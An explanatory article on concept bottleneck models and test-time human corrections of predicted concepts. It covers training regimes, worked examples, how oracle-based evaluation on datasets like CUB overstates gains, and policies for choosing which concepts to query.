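# Test-Time Human Intervention on Predicted Concepts

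## What it means to correct a predicted concept

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that first predicts a set of named concepts, such as "white throat" for a photograph of a bird or "bone spur" for an x-ray of a knee. It then predicts the label (the species, the severity of the arthritis) from those concepts alone. A person who thinks a predicted concept is wrong can overwrite it while the model is in use, and the model recomputes the label using the new value. Researchers call this a test-time intervention. It applies to one input and doesn't change the network's weights.

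Around 2009, computer-vision researchers were already building models of this kind to recognise faces and animals, but end-to-end networks, which go straight from pixels to label, soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the design with modern networks. Its models graded arthritis on knee x-rays slightly more accurately than an end-to-end network did. On bird photos, the best version got the species wrong 19.9% of the time, against 17.5% for the end-to-end network. In exchange for this lower accuracy, users gained the ability to intervene. A radiologist who realises that a predicted bone spur is only an artefact in the image can set that concept to "absent" and read off the new grade. The literature has grown quickly since then. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 works on these models,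 over 80% of which deal only with images.

### The model and its training

An input x has true concepts c and a true label y. The concept predictor g maps the input to predicted concept values, ĉ = g(x). The label predictor f maps those values to a predicted label, so the full model computes ŷ = f(g(x)). Usually g is a large network and f is a small one, often a single linear layer, so that a person can see how much each concept contributes to each label.

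Interventions work cleanly only because the label predictor f receives no information except the concepts. Koh and colleagues compare two designs without this restriction. A multi-task network predicts the concepts and the label side by side from the same image, so changing a concept does not change the label. In the other design, the label predictor receives both the image and the concepts. Changing a concept does affect the label in this design, but the image may still contain the evidence that misled the concept predictor, and nobody can alter one concept in isolation.

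Training a CBM takes examples that carry both concept labels and a final label. Koh and colleagues describe three ways to do it:

- Independent training fits g to predict the true concepts from the input and, separately, fits f to predict the label from the true concepts. The two parts meet only at test time, when f receives g's predictions.
- Sequential training fits g first and then fits f on g's predictions, so that f can adapt to g's typical mistakes.
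- Joint training fits both at once by minimising the label loss plus λ times the concept loss. A small λ lets g bend its concept values towards whatever helps to predict the label.

The choice of training regime matters for interventions because a person supplies, or tries to supply, true concept values. An independently trained f learned from true values, while the other two regimes fit f to the output of g, which has a different distribution. Knab and colleagues therefore say independent training is usually better where interventions matter, though it requires concept labels for both parts.

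### The operation, with a worked example

In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) define the operation as replacing the predicted concept vector ĉ with a new vector c̃. This vector holds the person's value for each concept in S, the set of concepts the person overwrites, and the original prediction for every other concept. The label predictor f then computes the new label f(c̃), without rerunning the concept predictor. If S is empty, the label is the original prediction. If S contains every concept, the image no longer affects the label, which depends only on the person's values and f.

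Suppose a model has to tell a white-throated sparrow from a song sparrow, using three concepts: white throat, yellow spot in front of the eye, and streaked breast. Its label predictor is linear, with invented weights:

score = 3 × throat + 2 × spot − 2 × breast − 2.5

The model predicts white-throated sparrow when the score is positive and song sparrow when it is negative, and the logistic function turns the score into a probability. The photograph shows a white-throated sparrow with its throat in shadow. Its true concepts are (1, 1, 0), but g outputs (0.1, 0.6, 0.3). The score is 0.3 + 1.2 − 0.6 − 2.5 = −1.6, so the model incorrectly predicts song sparrow.

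| Concepts corrected | Score | Probability of white-throated sparrow | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −1.6 | 17% | song sparrow |
| breast, 0.3 to 0 | −1.0 | 27% | song sparrow |
| spot, 0.6 to 1 | −0.8 | 31% | song sparrow |
| spot and breast | −0.2 | 45% | song sparrow |
| throat, 0.1 to 1 | 1.1 | 75% | white-throated sparrow |

Correcting the throat alone flips the label, but two accurate corrections to the other concepts together do not. In a linear model, each correction changes the score by the concept's weight times the change in its value, which is 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 for the throat and only 0.8 for the spot. The order in which a person corrects the concepts can therefore determine whether their corrections change the label.

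Nothing in the formula tests whether the supplied value is true. If someone mistakes a shadow for streaks and sets the breast to 1, the score falls to −3.0 and the model becomes more confident in the wrong species. An intervention is any replacement of a predicted value, and a correction is an intervention whose value is meant to be the true one. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of an intervention that is not a correction. If a user changes the size of a black bird with a black beak from medium to large and holds everything else fixed, the predicted species may change from crow to raven. The user is exploring how the model behaves and does not think it misread the photograph.

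In a standard CBM, the formula also leaves every concept outside S unchanged. This is a strong simplification because concepts tend to occur together. Park (2026) points out in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* that a bird with a black crown usually has a black throat and black underparts too, so learning about one should change the prediction for the others.

### What the label predictor receives

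The sparrow model uses soft concepts, meaning that f receives probabilities between 0 and 1. A model with hard concepts first rounds each probability to 0 or 1, normally at a threshold of 0.5. The sparrow's hard concepts would be (0, 1, 0), with a score of −0.5, and correcting the throat would raise the score to 2.5. Confirming the yellow spot would not change the score, because the spot's value is already 1. In the soft model, the same confirmation moved the spot from 0.6 to 1 and changed the score, so a user can change a soft model's output even by confirming its prediction of a concept. Soft concepts usually give better accuracy before any intervention, but they can also contain information about the label beyond whether the concept is present, a problem called leakage. Shin and colleagues also test a compromise that randomly draws several sets of hard concepts from the soft probabilities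 and averages the resulting predictions.

Some models feed f raw scores (logits), which have no upper or lower limit, so 0 or 1 is not a meaningful replacement. For their sequential and joint bird models, Koh and colleagues instead set the score to the 95th percentile of that concept's scores in the training data for "present" and to the 5th percentile for "absent". They call this method ad hoc and suspect that it made interventions less effective.

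Knab and colleagues note that a concept value of 0 can mean weak evidence that the concept is present, positive evidence that it is absent, or that its presence is unknown. For example, if a bird is photographed from behind, a person might enter 0 for "white throat" because the throat is out of view. This tells the model that the throat is not white, when it may well be.

Many concepts are alternative values of the same attribute. "Black wing", "brown wing" and "red wing" are all wing colours, and together they form a concept group. Koh and colleagues assume that a person names the true wing colour once, and they then overwrite every concept in the group. If they set only "brown wing" to 1, a mistaken high value for "black wing" would remain. The 112 concepts in the standard bird dataset fall into 28 groups, so ten corrections can be very different amounts of information depending on whether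 an experimenter counts concepts or groups. When the options in a group exclude one another, a model can reflect this in its predictions. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) does so with a softmax, a function that makes the probabilities of the options add up to one.

Concept embedding models, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced, replace the single number for each concept with a vector. For every concept the network computes two vectors from the image, v⁺ for "present" and v⁻ for "absent", and a probability p̂ that the concept is present. The label predictor receives the mixture

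p̂ v⁺ + (1 − p̂) v⁻

An intervention sets p̂ to 1 or 0, which selects v⁺ or v⁻ respectively. If the model predicts 0.1 for a concept that an expert knows to be present, the intervention replaces the mixture 0.1 v⁺ + 0.9 v⁻ with v⁺. Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning to Receive Help* that the ordinary CBM is the special case in which v⁺ is the number 1 and v⁻ is the number 0.

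A person correcting a concept in a plain CBM sets its whole value, but in an embedding model they only choose between two vectors, whose contents the network still computes from the image. Other designs, including the probabilistic variant ProbCBM, replace the image-based vector with a fixed, learned one for "present" or "absent". *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports that when ProbCBM's concept detector cannot recognise a concept, the two learned vectors end up nearly identical, so switching between them gives the label predictor almost no new information.

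### Four acts that resemble an intervention

Koh and colleagues stress that their interventions change a concept's value inside the model, whereas an intervention in causal science changes something in the world. Suppose that swelling often accompanies arthritis of the knee but does not cause it. Inducing swelling in a healthy knee would not give anyone arthritis, but correcting the model's value for swelling can still improve its prediction of the arthritis grade, because swelling is evidence of arthritis. The concept only needs to predict the label. For the same reason, a user who changes a concept's value and sees the prediction change learns how f uses the concept, but cannot be sure what would happen to a patient.

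Editing the input also differs from intervening on a concept. If someone retouched the sparrow photograph to brighten the throat, the concept predictor g would run on the new pixels, and any of its outputs might change, including ones that had been right. An intervention leaves the photograph unchanged and bypasses g for the chosen concepts.

An ordinary intervention lasts for one input, so the model will make the same mistake on the next shadowed throat. A person might also want to fix the model itself. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose concepts are based on stored image parts. A user can relabel or delete one of these parts, which changes the predictions for every later input that resembles it.

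Concept intervention is most similar to active feature acquisition, in which a classifier requests additional features at prediction time and weighs the value of each against its cost. For example, a doctor who orders a blood test acquires a feature that no x-ray contains. In an intervention, the model has already predicted the concept from the input, and a person replaces that prediction with a better value. The two overlap in practice. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) uses the same trade-off as feature acquisition to decide which concepts to ask a human about. A correction can also add a new measurement if the person knows something the image doesn't show, for example because they saw the bird from the front.

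### The datasets

Four image collections recur in this research, and they differ in what a "true" concept value is.

CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds) holds 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Non-expert crowdworkers marked 312 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, with one worker per annotation. Because these marks were noisy, Koh and colleagues gave every image of a species the majority value for that species on each attribute. They then kept as concepts the 112 attributes present in at least ten species. Most later work uses these class-level labels, which can contradict the photograph. Shin and colleagues cite images of black terns with white underparts that are labelled as black.

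The Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI) supplies 36,369 knee x-rays from 4,172 patients. The label is a four-level severity grade, and the ten concepts are graded findings such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Radiologists assessed each x-ray separately, so the concept labels are instance-level, though for most concepts only one reader graded each x-ray.

CheXpert is a large collection of chest x-rays labeled for findings such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* introduces the dataset to research on interventions.

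*SkinCon* (2023) describes a dataset of 3,230 photographs of skin disease that dermatologists annotated with 48 clinical concepts, only 22 of which appear in at least 50 images. *Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology* (2026) combines SkinCon with other expert-annotated sources into SkinLex, a dataset five times as large.

### Four premises

The case for letting people correct concepts rests on four claims, any of which can fail while the others hold.

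1. *People can judge the concepts better than the model does.* Koh and colleagues expect interventions to be most useful where concepts are easier to identify than the label: many people can name a wing colour who could not name the species. The comparison that counts, however, is between the person and g. On CUB the concept predictor errs on only about 3% of values, or three to four of the 112 in an average image, and the crowdworkers' own annotations were too noisy to use unprocessed.

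2. *A true correction improves the decision.* This depends on what f has learned to do with the concept, and on whether the concept's slot means what its name suggests. Colamonaco and colleagues object that a standard CBM gives users no way to check. A concept named "has stripes" may in fact respond to background texture.

3. *A few corrections are enough.* Expert time is expensive, and nobody will review 112 attributes for each photograph. Shin and colleagues found that a single wrong concept went with a 25% increase in species errors on CUB, which suggests that fixing very few values could help a great deal, provided that someone can find them.

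4. *People will make the corrections.* They have to notice the error, care enough to change it and trust that the change will do something. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, who studied 705 participants, cut their models down to six concepts to keep the mental load bearable. Knab and colleagues judge that systematic evaluation with real users is still scarce.

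Koh and colleagues ran their tests with an oracle, a simulated person who always returns the value recorded in the dataset, and most later studies have done the same. An oracle always answers and is never wrong about a concept by the dataset's standard. These experiments therefore assume that people judge well and will act, and can test only whether true corrections help and how many are needed.

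## How much accuracy perfect corrections recover

The standard oracle test starts with a model's unassisted prediction on a test example. A selection policy picks a concept or concept group, the oracle replaces its predicted value with the one recorded in the dataset, and the label predictor f computes a new label. The experimenter repeats this until the oracle has replaced every predicted value. Averaging over all test examples gives the intervention curve, which plots label accuracy against the number of concepts corrected. The curve starts at the model's unassisted accuracy and ends at its accuracy when f receives only recorded values.

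### The curve and the area under it

Many papers reduce the curve to a single number, the normalised area. Park divides the area under the curve by the length of the horizontal axis, which amounts to averaging the accuracy over all steps:

area ≈ (A(0) + A(1) + … + A(K)) / (K + 1)

Here A(n) is the accuracy after n corrections and K is the largest number of corrections on the axis.

Both summaries leave out the labels that corrections make wrong. If one correction per photograph fixes the labels of ten birds in a hundred and makes four correct labels wrong, the curve rises by six points and doesn't show the four new errors. The horizontal axis also counts every concept the oracle answers, whether or not the model had it wrong. Park's plain CBM gets about 95% of the concept values on CUB right, so on an average photograph only five or six of the 112 "corrections" change a wrong answer and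 the rest confirm a right one.

The area also mixes a model's starting accuracy with its gain from corrections. A model that stays at 80% and one that climbs in a straight line from 60% to 100% both have an area of 80%. The area also depends on where the axis begins and ends. *TRACE* (2026) describes a model that uses 3D scans to assess how brain tumours respond to treatment. Its summary score averages performance over one to eight corrections, leaving out the uncorrected start. The order of corrections can also change the curve greatly, even with the same model and oracle. When the oracle corrected the most influential concepts first, the curve rose steeply for about five concepts and then levelled off. In random order, it fell below its starting point after more than two corrections.

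### The first results

Koh and colleagues introduced this test in 2020. On the OAI knee x-rays, they measured the root mean squared error (RMSE) of the predicted grades, which are on a scale from 0 to 3. To choose the order of corrections, they corrected each of the ten concepts on its own in a held-out validation set and ranked them by how much this reduced the error. They used the same order for every patient. Correcting the first two concepts cut the RMSE from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

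Those concept values came mostly from a single radiologist, while the grade came from two readers, with a procedure for settling certain disagreements. Koh and colleagues take the result as a hint that one radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, but add that only careful human studies could show this. The result also calls for caution because the OAI recorded most of these findings only for participants who had a grade of at least 2 in some knee at some visit. The dataset's users filled in zeros for everyone else, so most of the oracle's answers for those participants follow from the grades rather than from anyone's reading of the x-ray.

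On CUB, the oracle corrected whole concept groups in random order, and it had to correct several groups to produce a large gain in accuracy. Many of these corrections probably didn't help identify the bird, since the oracle may correct leg colour when only the beak separates two species. Koh and colleagues call their CUB results optimistic because they assume that the oracle makes no mistakes and that all birds of a species share the same concept values.

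The training method also mattered. On OAI, the independently trained model had the lowest error once all ten concepts were correct, but before any corrections its error was slightly higher, at 0.435 against 0.418 for the sequential and joint models. An independent f learns from true concept values, so it does worse with g's predictions, and each correction brings its input closer to its training data. For the other two models, corrections move the input away from the training data. If g tends to output 0.7 for a bone spur that is present, a sequentially trained f learns to interpret 0.7, and correcting the value to 1 gives it an input unlike those it was trained on.

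On CUB too, corrections helped the independent model most. Before corrections, it got the species wrong 24.0% of the time, compared with 24.3% for the sequential model and 19.9% for the joint model. To test whether the ad hoc raw scores were limiting the other two models' gains, Koh and colleagues rebuilt the joint model so that f received probabilities. This version gained more from corrections than the original, but its initial error was higher, at 22.4%.

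The form of f also affected how much corrections helped. On OAI, corrections were less effective when f was a single linear layer than when it was a small three-layer network, although both versions were about equally accurate before any correction. Koh and colleagues could not explain this. Two models with the same label and concept accuracy can therefore differ in how much they gain from a person's corrections.

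### Plain models in 2026

Park's November 2026 study reports figures for a plain CBM with hard concepts. Besides CUB, it uses CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each contain 60,000 small photographs, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. The oracle corrected the model's concept predictions starting with the least certain.

| Dataset | Concepts | Source of the "true" values | Accuracy before corrections | Normalised area |
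|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 112 | crowdworkers, by majority vote | 67.3% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 143 | CLIP | 68.8% | 81.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 892 | CLIP | 38.0% | 45.2% (first 100 corrections only) |

On CUB, five corrections raised accuracy from 67.3% to 76.8%, so the model still got 23.2% of the photographs wrong. The area under the curve is much higher, at 96.0%, because it averages over a long stretch in which the oracle has already supplied most of the answers. For someone who has time for five corrections, the rise in accuracy is the relevant figure.

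The CIFAR figures need a different caveat because the oracle's corrections might differ from those of a person looking at the same photograph. A language model generated the concept lists, and the oracle's labels for which concepts each photograph shows come from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text.

The accuracy that corrections can recover also depends on the concept predictor. The CIFAR models in the table used a small image network. When Park used CLIP's own image encoder instead, setting every concept to its recorded value raised the plain CBM's accuracy from 86.7% to 89.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 62.0% to 75.1% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 gain required setting all 892 concepts, and the first 50, in random order, added only two points. No one is likely to check 892 concepts for one small photograph, so most of that gain is unattainable in practice.

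### The accuracy left when every concept is true

The right end of the curve is a ceiling, because no further corrections are possible. On CIFAR-100, the model still got a quarter of the images wrong even with every concept corrected. This may be because the concepts don't contain enough information to determine the label, or because f hasn't learned to use the information they do contain.

The accuracy that perfect corrections can reach varies widely between datasets. Shin and colleagues found that correcting every concept reduced the error to 0% on CUB but only to about 29% on SkinCon, a collection of skin photographs. The SkinCon task was only to tell benign from malignant, using 22 concepts. Because 87% of the images belong to one class, Shin and colleagues averaged the error over the two classes, so a model that always gave the same answer would have an error of 50%. Correcting all 22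 concepts therefore removed less than half of that error.

Corrections help even less on some other datasets. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that they barely changed performance on MPI3D and Shapes3D, two sets of images of simple objects, because the concepts were weak predictors of the label. *CBM-Bench* (2026) finds that models with hard concepts often have limited accuracy when the concepts cover too little of the task, whereas soft concepts can recover some of the lost accuracy by carrying extra information.

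An experimenter can estimate the ceiling before building a full model by training a classifier on the true concepts alone. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) do this with a linear classifier in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*. They consider the usual 112 CUB concepts complete because these predict the species perfectly, and they also build a harder version with only 22. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) reports that several models that did not benefit from corrections on an incomplete version of CUB did benefit on the complete one. A model that responds well to corrections on the full CUB may therefore not do so on a task with an incomplete concept list, and most real tasks have incomplete lists.

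### Why CUB has a perfect ceiling

The 0% error on CUB is due in large part to the majority vote that gave every photograph of a species the same concept values. If more than half of the crow photographs are marked "black wing", every crow photograph gets that label, including those where the wings are out of view.

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that no two species share the same set of 112 values. Once the oracle has filled them all in, f only has to look up the matching species. In principle, eight yes-or-no answers would be enough to tell 200 species apart, since 2⁸ is 256, so 112 is far more than the minimum.

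The class-level labels describe the typical bird of the species, not the bird in the photograph. Saralajew and colleagues compared these labels with the original crowdworker marks for each image and found that they agree on about 82% of image–concept pairs. Keeping only the marks the crowdworkers were most certain of raised agreement to just 84%. The labels and marks can differ because the part is not visible, the bird is unlike most of its species, or the crowdworker made a mistake. A concept predictor that exactly reproduced the crowdworkers' marks would therefore score about 82% against the class-level labels. Models that score 95% or more must be inferring some values from the species' overall appearance.

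Saralajew and colleagues then estimated the maximum accuracy without class-level labels. They tested three types of classifier that predicted the species from the original marks for each image. The best, a small neural network, got 37.5% right. This isn't a strict limit, because the marks contain errors and yes-or-no answers can miss subtle differences visible in an image. Still, it is far below both the 100% that class-level labels allow and the 70% or more that common models reach before any correction.

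Corrections also help less without the majority vote. When Shin and colleagues trained and corrected a model on CUB without it, correcting concepts in random order or in order of uncertainty did not reduce the error at all. Correcting the concepts the model had most wrong first, which no real user could do, reduced the error less than it did with the vote, and the error began to rise again after about ten corrections.

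This undermines the comparison between the oracle and a human expert. To supply the class-level value for a wing that is out of view, or for a bird with unusual plumage, a person has to know which species it is and what that species normally looks like, and someone who already knows the species doesn't need the model. *Measuring What Matters* counts 123 papers on concept bottleneck models since 2020, of which 72 use CUB, so much of the evidence for interventions comes from this unusually favourable case.

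### What majority voting does to atypical examples

Majority voting also mislabels birds that don't look like the rest of their species, such as the minority of black terns with white underparts. The dataset records black underparts for these birds too, so f learns to associate black terns only with black underparts.

If g correctly reports the white belly in a photograph of one of these terns, f may reject the right species, and it is more likely to get the species right if g wrongly reports black. Shin and colleagues found that a correction reduces the error on such birds only when it changes the value to black, the majority's value. A user who truthfully enters "white" can therefore turn a correct species label into a wrong one. The oracle avoids this only by entering "black", which is false for the bird in the photograph.

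The birds that lose out often belong to a recognisable group, since males, females and young birds of one species can have different plumage. Shin and colleagues worry about the same effect in data about people, and give the example of a model that predicts occupation from a photograph, with race among its concepts. If most physicians in the training data were white and the experimenter applied a majority vote, the model might recognise an Asian physician as a physician only when it misidentified their race.

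### Noise, hidden concepts and variation

Real datasets differ in too many ways to show why corrections work on one and fail on another. Shin and colleagues therefore generated artificial data with 100 concepts and 100 classes. Each class has a fixed list of concept values, about 80% of them 0, as in CUB. The classes come in pairs, and the two classes in each pair differ in exactly two values. Each input is the concept values multiplied by a random matrix, plus random noise. Shin and colleagues ran three tests, varying one property in each and correcting the most uncertain concepts first.

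The first test varied the amount of input noise. At a variance of 0.1, the model made almost no errors and needed no corrections. Halving the error took two corrections at a variance of 0.5 and 17 at 2.0. This kind of noise affects only g's concept predictions, so an oracle can repair the damage completely by correcting enough concepts, but the number of corrections needed rises quickly with the noise.

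When half of the concepts were hidden from the model but still affected the class, about 13% of the labels were still wrong after the oracle had corrected all the other concepts. The classes in the dataset come in pairs that differ in two concepts, and both of those concepts are hidden for about a quarter of the pairs. The model can't distinguish the classes in these pairs, so it guesses and is wrong half the time, which gives an error of about 12.5%. No selection policy or better training can lower this error, because the missing information is not among the concepts a person can correct.

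The third test varied the examples within each class by flipping each concept value with some probability. More variation raised the error both before any corrections and after all of them. As with the black tern, when a class has no fixed appearance, even a perfect description of one example leaves doubt about its class. Majority voting removes this variation from the dataset, although real birds of the same class still vary.

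Shin and colleagues also varied how many classes resemble each other. Halving the error took five corrections when classes came in groups of ten near-identical ones, and twelve when no class closely resembled another. If a model has already narrowed the choice to a few similar classes, correcting a single concept that distinguishes them can be enough to identify the right one.

### Robots with a known rule

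*Measuring What Matters* takes the artificial approach further, with data whose labelling rule the experimenters wrote themselves. Its first task is to sort pictures of cartoon robots into two invented types, Glorps and Drents. Five features each count equally towards "Glorp": a closed mouth, a round body, a round head, antennae and triangular ears. Pointy feet count for more, while knees and elbows count against:

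score = 6 × (number of the five features) + 8 × pointy feet − 3 × knees − 2 × elbows − 16.5

The higher the score, the more likely the robot is to be a Glorp. Someone who knew every feature could classify 99% of the robots correctly. The pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and the model's detector for knees does no better than chance.

The benchmark measures the gain from corrections against an ordinary end-to-end network, which reached 88% accuracy here. This is stricter than comparing a CBM with its own accuracy before corrections, because someone who cares only about accuracy could use the ordinary network instead.

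The experimenters trained a plain CBM on two lists of concepts. One contains seven concepts from the rule, including whether the feet are pointy or flat. The other imitates what annotators might write down after seeing a limited sample. Only six of the ten foot shapes appear in the training pictures, so this list has a separate concept for each of those six and none for "pointy".

| Concept list | No corrections | Up to 1 | Up to 3 | All |
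|---|---|---|---|---|
| seven concepts from the rule | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| twelve concepts from a limited sample | 77.6% | 83.5% | 84.5% | 85.7% |

With the rule's own concepts, the CBM started below the ordinary network and ended four points above it. A single correction per robot recovered almost all of the gain, largely because the oracle could supply the knees that the detector could not identify. The remaining errors come mostly from the elbows, which appear in the rule but not on the list. Elbows determine the sign of the score for about one robot in six, and it follows from the rule that an f without them can be right on at most 93% of robots.

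With the second list, the CBM remained about two points below the ordinary network even after the oracle corrected every concept. In the test pictures, 40% of the robots have a foot shape that did not appear in training. For these robots, the true value of all six foot concepts is "absent", so f receives no information about whether the feet are pointy. With all concepts corrected, the model classified 77% of these robots and 92% of the others correctly, compared with 91% and 93% for the first list.

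The experimenters also tried three models that pass extra information from the image to f, including a concept embedding model, and none beat the ordinary network with the second list. The embedding model had picked up the missing information. A probe trained on its embeddings for the unfamiliar robots could distinguish pointy from flat feet 99% of the time. But the model encoded those feet differently from the familiar ones, so an f trained only on familiar feet could not use this information.

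A constraint on f can also remove most of the benefit of corrections. Knees appear in both types of robot, so a designer might reasonably prevent f from counting them as evidence against "Glorp". In the experiment, this constraint set the weight on knees to zero. Accuracy before corrections improved because f no longer relied on a knee detector that did no better than chance. But correcting every concept then added only one or two points, compared with about eight for the unconstrained model. The unconstrained model was more accurate after correction, so choosing between the models by uncorrected accuracy alone would have favored the wrong one.

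### Checking Sudoku boards

The benchmark's second task is to decide whether a completed Sudoku board with handwritten digits is valid. There are 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. A concept holds if its row, column or block contains the digits 1 to 9 once each, and a board is valid only if all 27 hold. The model may decline to answer when it is unsure, but it must be right on 99% of the boards it answers. A person then checks some of the concepts on the boards it declined. The score is the share of boards the model ends up deciding, minus the average share of concepts the person checked.

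On clearly legible boards, the plain CBM saved 79.8% of the work without help, while an ordinary network saved 2.6%. Letting a person check up to three concepts per declined board raised the CBM's figure to 81.9%, though the gain was within the noise. When the person checked all 27 concepts, the model decided more boards, but the work saved fell to 74.5% because the extra checking took more work than it saved.

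Even a small error rate in g can leave many boards with at least one wrong concept, because each board has 27 concepts. If each concept is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, then 1 − 0.99²⁷, or 24%, of boards contain an error. At 3%, the share is 56%. In the experiment, blurring the boards made each concept only a few points less accurate, but the share of boards with an error rose from a quarter to more than half. On the blurred boards, the plain CBM saved 58.8% of the work without checks and 66.6% with up to three.

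In three of the four designs, including the plain CBM, 38% to 49% of the declined boards on the legible set stayed undecided even after the oracle verified every concept. Here the 27 concepts fully determine the answer, so the cause was not a missing concept. The label predictors had not fully learned the rule and still gave low-confidence predictions for invalid boards that broke only a few constraints.

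## Choosing which concept to ask about

The benefit of answering five questions depends on which concepts they cover. An answer helps little if the model already had the right value or if f gives the concept almost no weight. Researchers studied this problem before neural CBMs existed, in a setting that resembles a game of twenty questions.

### An interactive field guide

Branson, Van Horn and colleagues (2014), in *The Ignorant Led by the Blind*, describe a program that identifies 200 bird species with its user's help. Their article brings together work they began publishing in 2010. Few people can name a blue-headed vireo, but most can pick out a bird's main colour or click on its beak. The program first estimates the probability of each species from the photograph. It then shows the user one question at a time and updates the probabilities after each answer, in essence by this rule:

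p(species | image, answer) ∝ p(species | image) × p(answer | species)

The last factor comes from crowdsourced data on how people describe each species. If 80% of people call a species' head blue and 20% call it grey, the answer "grey" counts against that species but doesn't rule it out.

To choose a question, the program calculates how uncertain the species prediction would be after each possible answer, and weights these results by how likely each answer is. It looks for the question that should remove the most uncertainty, taking into account how many seconds a person needs to answer. It can choose from 312 yes-or-no questions, 29 questions with several options and 15 requests to click on a body part. The program makes this choice during the session because a decision tree prepared in advance would need an unmanageable number of branches.

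The vision algorithms alone correctly identified the species in 56.8% of the photographs. With a user's answers, identifying a bird took an average of 20.53 seconds of human time. An earlier version took 58.4 seconds, before Branson and colleagues improved the algorithms and added multiple-choice questions. They also tested the tool with 27 people.

In a CBM, by contrast, the answer replaces g's value and f recomputes the label, so a wrong answer carries as much weight as a right one. But a CBM doesn't need the assumption the rule above relies on, that once the species is known the image gives no further information about the answer. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* identifies this assumption as the main difference from the 2010 system and reports better results.

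### Fixed orders and adaptive policies

The simplest policy is to ask the same questions in the same order for every input. Koh and colleagues did this on the knee x-rays, ranking each finding by how much correcting it alone reduced the error. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* uses a stronger version called Greedy, which picks the concept whose correction helps most on a validation set, then the concept that adds most once the first is known, and so on. The two methods give different orders when concepts overlap. If a black crown and a black throat identify much the same birds, ranking them separately puts both near the top, while Greedy ranks the throat lower once the crown is known.

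An adaptive policy selects concepts for each input separately. In one of the paper's photographs, a bird sits with its wings closed and its tail in shadow. The greedy policy selects bill shape and wing colour, which the model can already infer from the image. The adaptive policy selects the colour under the tail and the shape of the wings, which the model can't infer, though a person looking at the photograph may not be able to see them either.

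Adaptive policies also differ in whether they take earlier answers into account. Shin and colleagues score every concept once, from the model's initial predictions, and correct the concepts in descending order of score. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* recalculates the scores after each answer. Recalculating can matter a lot when an answer rules out some of the likely labels, because a concept that distinguished those labels may no longer be worth asking about.

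### The criteria and a worked example

Shin and colleagues compare six ways to score a concept. In the formulas below, entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, measures how uncertain a prediction is. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p ‖ q) = Σ p ln(p/q), measures how far a new distribution p is from an old one q. The label distribution is ŷ(i=0) after concept i is set to 0 and ŷ(i=1) after it is set to 1.

- Random selection (RAND) gives each concept a random score.
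- Uncertainty of concept prediction (UCP) uses sᵢ = H(ĉᵢ). For yes-or-no concepts, this puts the concept whose probability is closest to 0.5 first.
- Contribution of the concept to the target prediction (CCTP) uses sᵢ = Σⱼ |ĉᵢ × ∂fⱼ/∂ĉᵢ|, where fⱼ is the output for label j. It multiplies the concept's predicted value by the sensitivity of each output to that concept.
- Expected change in target prediction (ECTP) uses sᵢ = (1 − ĉᵢ) D(ŷ(i=0) ‖ ŷ) + ĉᵢ D(ŷ(i=1) ‖ ŷ). It tries both possible answers, measures how far each would move the label distribution, and averages the two using the model's own probabilities for the answers.
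- Expected uncertainty decrease in target prediction (EUDTP) uses sᵢ = (1 − ĉᵢ) H(ŷ(i=0)) + ĉᵢ H(ŷ(i=1)) − H(ŷ). This printed score is the expected change in entropy, so the expected decrease is its negative, and the concept with the largest decrease comes first.
- Loss on concept prediction (LCP) uses sᵢ = |ĉᵢ − cᵢ|, the size of the model's error. Nobody can use it in practice, because anyone who knew every true value cᵢ would have no need to ask. It serves only as a reference point.

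An invented model with three concepts shows how much the criteria can disagree. Its probability for the positive label is the logistic function of

−9 + 0.2a + 4b + 6c

and g predicts a = 0.5, b = 0.8 and c = 0.99. The sum is 0.24, which gives a probability of 56%.

| Concept | Predicted value | Entropy (UCP) | Value × weight (CCTP) | Expected divergence (ECTP) | Expected entropy decrease (EUDTP) |
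|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| b | 0.8 | 0.50 | 3.2 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| c | 0.99 | 0.06 | 5.9 | 0.008 | 0.01 |

UCP selects a because g's prediction for it is no better than chance. But f gives a so little weight that the answer can only move the label's probability to 53% or 58%. CCTP selects c, which has the largest weight, but the model is already 99% sure of c, so the answer will almost certainly leave the prediction unchanged. ECTP and EUDTP both select b. The label's probability rises to 74% if b is present and falls to 5% if it is absent.

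The white-throated sparrow from the start of this account shows a weakness of UCP. Its predicted values were 0.1 for the white throat, 0.6 for the yellow spot and 0.3 for the streaked breast, and only correcting the throat changed the label. UCP picks the spot first, then the breast, and the throat last, because the model is wrongly confident about the throat. CCTP gives the same order. It multiplies by the predicted value, so it gives low scores to concepts that the model wrongly predicts to be absent. ECTP puts the throat first, with an expected divergence of 0.09, against 0.06 for the spot and 0.04 for the breast. The model gives a white throat a probability of only 10%, but confirming it would change the label prediction so much that this answer accounts for most of the expected divergence.

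### Savings on bird photographs

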